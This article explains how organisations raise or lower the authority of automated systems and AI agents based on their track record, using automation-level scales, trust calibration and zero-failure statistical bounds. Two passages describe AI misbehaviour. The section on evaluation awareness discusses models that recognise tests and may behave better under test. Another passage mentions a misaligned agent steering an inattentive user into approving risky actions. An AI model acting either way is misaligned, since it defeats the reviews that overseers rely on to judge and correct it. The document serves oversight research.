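# Matching the authority of automated systems to their track record

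## Authority, reliability and trust: the basic ideas

Human-automation control research studies how people and automated systems share decisions. It developed around autopilots, factories and remotely operated vehicles, and now extends to software that manages other software, including AI agents. One of its oldest practical problems is how much an organisation should let a system do without asking for approval, and how that should change as the system's record of successes and failures grows.

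An online shop might run on two hundred identical copies of a server program, called instances. Sometimes an instance fails. For example, its memory may fill up so that it stops answering customers. A monitor sends every instance a test request every ten seconds and reports a failure after three missed replies. The usual fix is to kill the instance and start a new one. This is a form of remediation, which means an action that changes a running service to end an incident.

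The shop introduces a restart program in stages. For the first few months, the program only posts suggestions in the on-call engineer's chat window, and the engineer types the restart command. Later, each suggestion comes with an approve button, and the program performs the restart once the engineer presses it. Finally, the program restarts instances on its own and logs each restart. Most restarts are harmless, but an instance may hold an order it has not yet saved. And if the instances are failing because their database is overloaded, many new instances connecting at once will make the problem worse.

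Each step changes the program's authority, which is what it may do without a new human decision. Its capability, which is what it can do with or without permission, stays the same because the code for restarting instances was there from the first day.

Reliability is the probability that a system performs a given kind of task correctly under stated conditions, so it can change when the conditions change, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the developers release a new version of the shop that needs ninety seconds to start. The monitor stops waiting for a new instance after thirty seconds, the restart program kills it, and the same happens to the next one. The restart program and its permissions are unchanged, but its reliability has fallen sharply. The track record, which is the log of successes and failures that engineers use to estimate reliability, will still look excellent for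 a while.

Trust and reliance are properties of the engineer. In *Trust in automation* (2004), the human-factors researchers Lee and See define trust as, roughly, the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting the system act or accepting its advice. To distinguish the two, they use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow. An engineer who hears a bad story about restart programs from a friend at another firm may trust this one less, even though its performance hasn't changed. The same engineer, at three in the morning with forty alerts open, may rely on it more despite trusting it less, approving every restart because there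 is no time to check.

### Levels and stages of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, where people had tended to describe a system as either automated or not. They studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, which a person directs from a distance. Fully independent robots were not yet feasible, so the interesting arrangements were those between manual control and full automation. An experimental arm then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt by following a stored program. It gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled, then turned it again if the force on the arm showed that the nut was still attached. The operator could take over by pulling on a control stick or pressing a stop button.

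In the form that later became usual, the levels run as follows, with the restart program as illustration.

| Level | What the computer does | The restart program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The engineer finds the dead instance and restarts it |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every possible remedy |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists a restart and a move to another machine |
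| 4 | Suggests one option | Suggests a restart; the engineer types the command |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Restarts when the engineer presses a button |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | Restarts after sixty seconds unless the engineer cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Restarts and posts a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Restarts and writes to a log |
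| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its own rules call for it | Restarts and posts a message only about cases it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Selects and performs every action, and ignores the person | Restarts with no report and no means of intervention |

The shop's three steps are levels 4, 5 and 8. The move from level 5 to level 6 is bigger than it looks, because a restart no longer has to wait if the engineer is asleep. From level 7 upwards, the authority to restart hardly changes, but less information comes back, so there is less chance that anyone will notice the program going wrong.

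Critics have objected that a one-dimensional scale makes every gain in automation a loss of human control, and that it does not help designers choose a level. The scale was never meant as a design method, and Sheridan himself later remarked that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) partly answers the objection by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can be at a different level on each. In the version of the restart program with an approve button, the monitor automatically gathers the replies and classifies an instance as dead. Selection is only partly automatic, because the program proposes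 a restart and the engineer confirms it. Execution is automatic once the engineer presses the button.

Dividing the arrangement into stages shows a weakness that the single scale hides. The engineer has authority over the third stage but sees only the output of the second. If the monitor mistakes a slow start for a failure, the engineer will read in the chat window that the instance has failed, and approving a restart will seem the obvious choice.

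Parasuraman and colleagues' primary criterion for choosing the level of automation at each stage is its effect on human performance. Automation changes a person's work as well as removing some of it, and can add new demands for coordination. An engineer who has not restarted anything by hand for a year may be slow when the program fails. Reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action are secondary criteria. Suppose the program is right 99% of the time for both web servers and databases. A mistaken web server restart removes one two-hundredth of the shop's capacity for a minute, while a mistaken database restart may close the shop. The two tasks could reasonably get different levels of automation even though the program's record is the same for both.

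### Misuse, disuse and appropriate trust

Operators err by relying on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for a day and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call the first error misuse, which is over-reliance that leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They call the second disuse, which is the neglect or underuse of automation.

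Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, and many of those to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. When faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's monitor catches 99% of failures and wrongly reports only 1% of healthy instances, and one check in a thousand meets a real failure. In 100,000 checks there are 100 real failures, of which the monitor reports 99, and 99,900 healthy instances, of which it reports 999. About ten alarms in eleven are false. An engineer who stops reading the alerts has an understandable reason, but will miss the real failures among them.

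Trust contributes to both errors, and Lee and See use three properties to describe how well a person's trust fits the system. One is calibration, the match between that trust and what the automation can do. On a graph of trust against capability, perfect calibration is the diagonal. Points above it represent overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which can lead to disuse.

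Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, or how steep the person's own line on that graph is. Say the restart program gets 98% of its restarts right until a bad release, and 70% afterwards. An engineer whose trust slips from 95% to 90% has poor resolution, because a large drop in the program's reliability has produced only a small drop in trust. Writing trust as a percentage is a simplification, since trust is an attitude and not a forecast, but on these figures the engineer was nearly calibrated before the release and overtrusts the program by twenty points after it.

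Specificity is how well trust matches the reliability of a particular component at a particular moment. If the program is right 99% of the time about web servers and 60% about databases, an engineer who gives "the program" a trust of 80% is about right on average, assuming equal numbers of each, but that trust is too low for web servers and too high for databases. They will double-check web server restarts unnecessarily and approve database restarts without checking them enough. Lee and See call this a lack of functional specificity. Trust has temporal specificity when it changes as reliability changes. During a twenty-minute network fault, the monitor reports healthy instances as dead, so trust ought to fall for twenty minutes and then recover. An engineer who goes by the yearly average will approve many bad restarts during the fault.

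Lee and See partly explain how people could come to trust a system so precisely. They say trust can rest on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and has done, which includes its track record. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. An engineer could have foreseen the restart program's trouble with the heavier release by knowing about the thirty-second limit, but not from the program's record alone.

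Studies of trust between people suggest that trust tends to be fragile when it rests on a single basis and holds up better when it rests on several. The same is plausibly true of trust in machines, but these studies did not test that.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Whoever sets the permissions faces a matching problem too. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate authority to ability, control, responsibility and accountability in systems that include AI. The central principle in this line of work, which took shape in the design of highly automated cars, is an ordering:

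responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

An actor should have authority only over tasks it is able to perform, and should be held responsible only for things it had authority to decide. Ability here includes resources such as time and tools as well as capability.

The ordering applies to people as much as to machines. At level 6, the engineer has sixty seconds to veto a restart. With forty alerts open, they have the authority to veto but not the ability. If the shop then blames them for the lost orders, their responsibility exceeds both their ability and their actual control, because the machine did the whole job.

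Designers sometimes knowingly break the rule that authority should match ability. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, the car could take over and brake in an emergency that left the driver no time to react. The driver could still override the car because the law at the time required it, even though the driver was assumed to be less able than the car at that moment.

The car designers also separated the authority to control the car from the authority to change who controls it. HAVEit's automation could normally propose a different mode but not impose one, though exceptions included emergencies and drowsy drivers. Similarly, the restart program could be allowed to restart instances without having any power over its own permissions. It could report that it qualifies for promotion, meaning an increase in authority in response to evidence, and a person would make the change.

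### The scale applied to AI agents

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment such as a computer or a website. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over its part at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and acts over long stretches and asks the user for preferences and expertise, and the user may have no direct way to take control. The agent contacts an approver only when it cannot proceed without them, for example because it needs a password or because an action is consequential enough to require approval. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

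They run one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, through all five levels with the same model and tools, changing only the user's part. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without involving its user, and they treat it as a decision separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent can ask before every step, and a program with access only to a calculator can run unattended all day.

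Autonomy in this sense is close to authority as the term was used for the restart program, but the developer builds autonomy into the agent, while the organisation running the agent grants it authority. The organisation may grant less authority than the agent's autonomy would allow.

The levels do not correspond exactly to the older ten. An agent with an approver asks permission for some actions and performs the rest without asking, so it is at about level 5 for the first kind and level 7 or 8 for the rest. Its authority therefore depends heavily on the list of actions that need approval, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may have trouble telling which actions are consequential.

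They also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it. The certificate is therefore a kind of authority ceiling, a limit that stays in place, however good the agent's record, until a human raises it.

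The certified level limits what an agent may do, but it is little evidence of reliability. An agent could prove that it always consults its user and still give bad advice. Changes to the agent or its surroundings trigger renewal, but the proposal has no rule that lowers the certified level after a run of failures in service.

The "assisted evaluation" that Feng and colleagues sketch for measuring autonomy may also fail to distinguish limits on an agent's authority from limits on its capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. But one agent may fail the first round because its developers made it wait for approval, and another because it is not good enough to finish alone. If both then pass with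 the same amount of help, they receive the same level. Logs of what the user did might show which limit applied to each agent.

### The grant and the reliance

In the shop, management grants the system authority, while each engineer adjusts how much to rely on it. The grant changes on a particular day and applies to every engineer on the rota, and formal rules for promotion and demotion are meant to constrain it. Engineers adjust their reliance from one restart to the next, often without noticing, so researchers study it by experiment.

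A program's authority in practice can differ from the authority it was granted. An engineer who approves every suggestion within two seconds has in effect moved the program from level 5 to level 7 without anyone deciding to. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems for agents with an approver. They also describe a worse version, in which a misaligned agent, one whose objectives conflict with its user's, gradually gets an inattentive user to approve risky actions. A program can also have less authority than it was granted, as when management sets it to act alone but the engineers, who distrust it, switch it off at the start of every shift.

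Misuse and disuse are both errors of reliance. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it. Abuse is an error in granting authority to the system.

When management decides whether to let the program act alone, it will usually consider how many suggestions the engineers approved. The value of that evidence depends on how carefully the engineers checked. If they approved 500 restarts in a row out of habit, the log would look the same as if they had examined each one and judged the program right.

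## Statistical theory: how much a clean record proves

Suppose the engineers did check all 500 restarts, and every one was right. The program could still fail sometimes. A program that fails once in 5,000 restarts would get through 500 without a mistake about nine times in ten. But a program that fails once in ten restarts would almost never do so. The record therefore makes some failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows which.

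### The zero-failure bound

Let ε be the probability that a single restart goes wrong. Assume for now that ε is the same for every restart, and that the outcome of one restart has no bearing on the next. The chance that one restart goes right is then 1 − ε, and the chance that N in a row go right is (1 − ε)^N. The next step is to pick a small probability δ, usually 5%, and find the failure rate at which a clean record would be that unlikely:

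(1 − ε)^N = δ

A program with any higher failure rate would produce N clean runs less than 5% of the time, so the record excludes such rates with 95% confidence. Solving for ε gives the highest failure rate that a record leaves open:

ε = 1 − δ^(1/N)

For ten clean runs, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. For the shop's 500 restarts it is 0.6%. Solving for N instead gives the number of clean runs that a chosen tolerance requires, rounded up to a whole number:

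N = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence and low failure rates, N is close to 3/ε, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, use this formula to decide when an AI agent may stop asking for approval. Their software checks each command before an agent runs it, and either allows it, holds it for a person or blocks it. The software counts clean approvals separately for each "lane", a pairing of a resource with a type of action, such as documentation edits in one code repository. The operator states a tolerable failure rate for each type of action, and the formula gives the number of clean runs required.

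| Tolerated failure rate | Proposed types of action | Clean runs needed | Expected approvals if a rejection resets the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reading files, editing documentation and tests | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | Ordinary shell commands | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | Changing business logic or dependencies | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | None; shown for comparison | 598 | 3,807 |

They compare these thresholds with a common flat rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals. Under the tolerances they propose, ten approvals are between a fifteenth and a third of the evidence needed. They admit that their own product still ships with a threshold of ten.

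The 25.9% figure is the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after ten clean runs, not the chance that the eleventh run will fail. The simplest estimate of the failure rate is zero, and someone who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at one in twelve. Ten runs are too few to distinguish a program that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

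### Counters that reset

The last column of the table is much larger than the one before it because Taneja and Weber return the count to zero whenever a person rejects an action. Consider a program that fails exactly 10% of the time. From a fresh start, its chance of getting 29 actions right in a row is 0.9^29, or 4.7%, so on average it needs about 21 starts. Most of them end early, and the average start lasts 9.5 actions. Multiplying the two gives 202 decisions by a human reviewer, including the rejections. In general, with p = 1 − ε, the expected number is

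(1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) p^N)

This figure is for a program that only just meets the tolerance. A better program, with a true failure rate of 1%, needs only 34 decisions on average to complete a clean run of 29.

A program that fails 20% of the time, twice the tolerance, will also eventually produce 29 clean actions in a row, after about 3,200 decisions on average. The 95% confidence applies to a single attempt, not to the best run in a long history. A counter at 29 looks the same whether a good program reached it on its first run or a bad one on its hundredth. Taneja and Weber consider replacing the reset with an estimate that keeps the whole history, but they prefer a rule that an auditor can check by counting. The shop could get much of the benefit of both by keeping the counter and limiting the number of attempts.

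The number of approvals also matters because people tire of giving them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 5, an AI model from Anthropic, Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 skills (packages of instructions for agents). The software held ordinary shell commands for approval about 2.7 times per skill. At that rate, an operator would install about 143 skills before reaching the 392 approvals in the table. Taneja and Weber think several hundred approvals could be spread over months for frequent actions with small consequences. For rarer actions, they think the calculation mainly serves to record what nobody can responsibly automate. For the most severe types, such as deleting a repository, they set a limit on authority that stays in place regardless of the number of clean runs.

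### Correlation, long periods and many lanes

The formula treats 59 clean restarts as 59 separate pieces of evidence. If all of them came from one memory leak on one quiet afternoon, they are closer to a single piece, and none of them tested the program on an overloaded database or a slow new release. Correlation between runs raises the amount of evidence needed for a sound threshold, so Taneja and Weber treat N as a minimum.

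A low failure rate per action can also add up to near-certain failure over a period. At a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended restarts bring five failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. Managers who want to get through a quarter without a failure therefore have to set a target for the whole quarter and work out what record it requires. If they want 95% confidence that the program has at least a 95% chance of completing 1,000 restarts without a failure, they first need about 58,400 clean restarts, or 58 for each future restart.

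Promoting many lanes at once makes at least one wrong promotion more likely. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator with 100 lanes, each at 95% confidence, should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. This is the worst case, in which the agent is slightly too unreliable in every lane and gets one attempt in each. If the agent is reliable in most lanes, the operator should expect fewer wrong promotions. The operator can guard against the worst case by dividing the 5% chance of error among the lanes. With 100 lanes, each gets δ = 0.0005, and a tolerance of 5% then requires 149 clean runs per lane instead of 59.

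### What a reviewed record measures

The hardest problem is selection. While an engineer approves each restart, the record reflects the program and the engineer together, but after promotion the program runs without the engineer's approval. Taneja and Weber acknowledge that their ledger bounds the failure rate under review, while the operator needs to know the rate without review. They know of no way to derive the unreviewed rate from the ledger alone.

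The size of the gap depends partly on what the log counts. Suppose the program proposes a wrong restart 10% of the time, and the engineer stops 95% of the wrong ones. If the shop counts only the restarts that went ahead, it will record about one mistake in 180 restarts, but the rate will be one in ten after promotion, when the engineer no longer stops the wrong ones.

A counter that resets on rejection avoids this mistake, because every bad proposal that the engineer catches counts against the program, but it leaves out the ones the engineer misses. Suppose the engineer notices half of the wrong proposals and the others do no visible damage. Then 59 clean approvals show that the rate of noticed errors is below 5%, but the true rate could be 10%. If the engineer notices only one wrong proposal in ten, the true rate could be 50%.

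To correct for this, the shop would also have to measure the engineer, for example by putting deliberately bad suggestions in the queue and counting how many the engineer stops.

### Very rare failures

Even with a perfect reviewer, the zero-failure bound becomes impractical when the tolerable failure rate is very low. American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives the figure that Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in 2016: a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average human driver. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini converts this distance into 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour for twelve and a half years. The developer would probably update the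 software many times before the test ended.

The calculation ignores anything known about the car before its first mile. Developers usually know a good deal from the design, simulation and checks on the code. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the record. It begins with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and revises those probabilities as results come in. In the zero-failure bound, "95% confidence" means that an unacceptable car would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the record, whereas in Bayesian inference it means that the car has a 95% probability of being acceptable, given the record and the prior.

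A full prior distribution is hard to justify. An engineer may have good grounds for 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure, but not for the exact shape of the distribution. If the engineer picks a mathematically convenient distribution and the test produces no failures, that choice can largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the choice. The engineer states only the beliefs they can defend, then takes the most pessimistic conclusion from all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs.

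Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple and thoroughly checked safety system backs up its machine learning. For the other 10%, the worst case is a car only just more dangerous than human drivers, since that is the hardest unacceptable car to detect. The odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the clean record needs to be only about twice as likely to come from the safe car as from the unacceptable one. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

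Good prior evidence can thus replace about three quarters of the driving. The remaining distance is still long compared with the more than 20 million miles that, according to Zhao and colleagues, the developer Waymo had driven autonomously on public roads by 2020. The saving also disappears once deaths occur. To show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion even with the 90% prior.

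### The confidence horizon

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how much longer a system can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen level. They call this amount of future operation the confidence horizon. Estimating it is a more modest goal than proving a tiny failure rate, but it may be all a regulator needs to decide whether to permit another year of operation.

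The simplest version of their method starts with Pp, the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. A system without such faults will never cause a mishap of the kind in question, though mishaps can still have other causes, such as a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness. If the system does have a fault, nobody knows how often it will cause a mishap, so the method assumes the worst frequency.

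Suppose the shop's managers are 92% confident that the restart program has no harmful fault. It has completed 1,000 restarts without a mishap, and they want to know how likely a mishap is in the next 5,000. A fault that strikes once in 100 restarts would almost certainly have appeared already, and one that strikes once in a million will probably not appear in the next 5,000 either. The worst case is in between, at about one in 2,700. A program with that fault had a 69% chance of passing the first 1,000 restarts, so the clean record lowers the probability of the fault only from 8% to 5.7%. If the fault is there, it has an 84% chance of striking in the next 5,000 restarts. The probability of a mishap is therefore 84% of 5.7%, or 4.8%, so the managers can be 95% confident of 5,000 more restarts without one.

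Only the ratio of future to past operation matters. Call the ratio k, and let s be the chance that a faulty program would have survived the past record. The probability of no mishap is then

(Pp + (1 − Pp) s^(k+1)) / (Pp + (1 − Pp) s)

and the method uses whichever s makes this smallest. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the prior confidence needed for different horizons, some of which are below.

| Future operation ÷ past operation (k) | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence | Future time ÷ past time, if the fleet grows steadily |
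|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.05 |

With a prior of 0.90 instead of 0.92, confidence in a future period five times as long as the past operation is 94%. In the bottom row, the prior is almost as high as the resulting confidence, so the record contributes very little. The method is most useful for moderate horizons, where an assessor can start with 82% confidence, run the system for a year and be 95% confident about the next year.

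The zero-failure bound required 58 past restarts for each future one, while here one past restart supports five future ones. The whole difference comes from the prior, so the prior deserves suspicion. Bishop and colleagues themselves cite expensive, carefully checked systems that turned out to have faults with very high failure rates. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. They think a high probability of zero faults is plausible for simple safety systems in controlled places such as mines and factories, but not for a car in ordinary traffic. For more complex systems, they replace "no faults" with "a failure rate below some very low figure". This works as long as the planned operation is short enough for that rate to add little risk.

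The horizon is an amount of operation, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate. The number on the road grows in proportion to time, so the total distance they have driven grows with the square of time. If the fleet has been growing for t years, a horizon of k times past operation allows the total to reach k + 1 times its present size. That happens when the elapsed time reaches √(k+1) times t, and so the time left is

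(√(k+1) − 1) × t

For k = 5, one year of clean operation supports about another year and five months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

Bishop and colleagues give an example in which five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. If the fleet stayed at five, the horizon would be ten years. If the factory instead added ten vehicles a month, the horizon would fall to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that would keep the horizon from falling below about fifteen months. Expanding the fleet therefore shortens the horizon, even if the new vehicles are identical to the old ones. The same would apply to the restart program if the shop connected it to more servers.

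### Koopman's objection

Bishop and colleagues use the word bootstrapping for the practice of starting small and using each clean period to justify a larger one. Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he applies the criticism to bootstrapping by miles, to phased deployment and to "probably perfect" arguments, which resemble arguments from a prior probability of having no faults. He concludes that testing a vehicle on public roads with no driver to intervene is unsafe, and that doing it in stages will not fix the problem.

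A mistaken prior can change the horizon greatly. If a company claims 92% confidence that its system has no faults but the evidence supports only 50%, the horizon is a fifth of past operation instead of five times. If the company runs the system for five times its past operation anyway, the chance of a mishap could be as high as 35%. A clean record does little to reveal the mistake in time, because the faults that matter most are rare enough not to have caused a failure during past operation.

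Koopman would base confidence on the safety case instead of on test driving. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bishop and colleagues describe earlier work in which Koopman and his co-authors proposed continuing to check safety during operation, using both accident figures and early warning signs such as near misses. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, similarly has developers update the safety case with what they learn in service. Near misses, which a count of accident-free miles leaves out, can then reveal a false assumption in the safety case before anyone is hurt.

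The conservative method answers part of the objection because it does not let a company create confidence by driving alone. The calculation requires prior evidence, presumably from a safety case, and at 92% most of the confidence has to be established before the first mile. The two positions are closer than the word "bootstrapping" suggests, and Bishop and colleagues thanked Koopman for comments on earlier versions of their paper.

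Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a separate question. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a developer is 80% confident that its car is about as safe as an average human driver, and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap during testing. One car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. The nine cars can then continue for another 4.3 months. The 10% is a worst-case figure and the true risk may be far lower, but other road users have not agreed to either level of risk. Strigini says in his slides that the approach allows decisions that limit the risk to the public, while the manufacturer still risks being badly wrong and having to recall its vehicles, but the public is also exposed if the manufacturer is badly wrong.

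The method also cannot continue after an accident caused by a fault, because such an accident removes all the confidence that rests on the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when one serious accident would be a strong warning. They leave to future work the case of a large fleet of acceptably safe cars, which will eventually have an accident.

### When the system or its setting changes

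All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. This may be nearly true for a vehicle in a mine. If developers update software every week, however, applying the assumption strictly would mean discarding the record after each update, though it would be careless to keep the record indefinitely regardless of the changes.

Zhao and colleagues take a position between the two. In their example, a car has driven the 69 million miles in one city without a death, and its developer wants to move it to a second. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the earlier miles count in full and the car needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, more than the first city required.

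The last figure is counterintuitive because the earlier record appears to leave the assessor worse off. The assessor began with strong evidence that the car is safe in the first city, but has only a weaker belief that it is no less safe in the second. Miles driven in the first city cannot rule out that the car is very safe there and unsafe in the second. Beyond a certain point, they make that possibility more prominent, and the testing needed in the second city starts to rise again. The same mathematics applies if the car stays in the first city and the developer replaces its software.

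*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the new setting its own prior, which makes the result less extreme. In its example, a car moves from summer to winter driving in the same city. The goal is to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events. Before any driving, the assessor is 80% confident for each season that the failure rate is ten times lower than that. The assessor is also 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter, because bad combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones.

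After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter driving, the method supports 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have had the same effect, so each of the older winter scenarios counts for roughly an eighth of a summer one. Additional winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot resolve the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. The ratio depends on the chosen priors and would differ for another system. The 90% confidence that summer is no worse is itself a judgement, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give no formula for deriving it from the weather and traffic figures.

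A record can also look too good because conditions hardly changed while it accumulated. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens if the assessor doubts that successive outcomes are independent. It studies software that monitors a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene, using a model in which the chance of an error may depend on how the previous decision turned out. If there is any doubt about independence, confidence rises at first as clean decisions accumulate, but eventually falls toward zero. An unreliable monitor can produce a very long clean run if conditions stay easy, so an extremely long run begins to look more like evidence of easy conditions than of a good monitor. This is a worst-case result, and the decline starts much later when there is little doubt about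 independence. Still, the shop should record how varied the 500 restarts were, as well as how many there were.

Salako and Muhammad mainly study what happens when the log lacks detail. The monitor can intervene when there is no danger, or fail to intervene when there is. Likewise, the restart program can kill a healthy instance or leave a dead one alone. Whether the log distinguishes these two types of error makes no difference until the first failure, after which it can matter enormously. In one of their examples, the system makes about 900 billion clean decisions before the failure. If the log records only "failure", confidence appears to return after about 10 billion more clean decisions, but an assessor who knows the type of failure and reasons conservatively would require about 10 trillion.

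Under weaker prior beliefs, no amount of further operation after an error is enough to show that a monitor is good. Suppose the assessor has grounds to believe only that a good monitor's total error rate is very low. A good monitor might then make one type of error occasionally and the other practically never. If the second type occurs, the assessor cannot rule out that the monitor is bad, however many successes follow. The assessor can avoid this problem with evidence, for instance from similar monitors, that even good ones sometimes make each type of error. An organization that wants to be able to restore a program's authority after a mistake should therefore already be logging mistakes by type when the mistake happens.

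### AI models that recognise a test

AI models add a complication that cars do not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness but did not always mention it in its written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned such awareness significantly more often than earlier models had. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, had found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length.

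These figures weaken the assumption that test cases are a fair sample of later work, though they do not show that the models behave worse outside tests. A model that can tell tests from real use is in effect operating in two settings, and applying the test evidence to real use requires confidence that the model behaves no worse there. In the car example, weather and traffic figures could support that kind of confidence. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, it behaves worse in real use, and more clean test results will not reveal this. A model might also recognise when its actions are queued for human approval, which would add to the selection problem in a reviewed record.

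In September 2026, OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stating that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card says readers should consider that absence together with the findings on evaluation awareness, the failures that remain and the limits of monitoring.

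## Formal rules for raising and lowering authority

Whether a system should act alone depends on its reliability, but also on how often a person would get the same task wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and what the organisation loses while waiting for a person to decide.

### Comparing the system with the person

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures by calculating the expected value of each option and choosing the higher one. The calculation requires the chance that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and how common failures are.

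A simplified version treats all errors alike. Let r be the reliability of the system, h the reliability of the person, L the loss from an error and D the cost of the delay while the person decides. The system should act alone when

(1 − r)L < (1 − h)L + D

which is the same as r > h − D/L. The system can be slightly less reliable than the person because it saves the delay.

Suppose the shop's engineer makes the right decision 98% of the time, and waiting for them costs $1,000 in lost orders. If a wrong action would cost $50,000, the program needs to be right more than 96% of the time. If it would cost $500,000, the threshold is 97.8%. As the cost of a wrong action grows, the threshold approaches 98% but never passes it, because the engineer working alone would also be wrong 2% of the time. If neither is good enough, the shop needs some other arrangement, such as having each check the other.

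The value h must be the success rate of whatever the program would replace. If the engineer currently approves the program's proposals, h is the success rate of the two together, which may be higher than that of either alone.

The shop has to infer r from a record. By the zero-failure bound, 74 clean runs give 95% confidence that r is above 0.96, and 135 give the same confidence that it is above 0.978. When the potential loss is ten times larger, the shop therefore needs less than twice as many clean runs, because the engineer's own error rate limits how good the program has to be.

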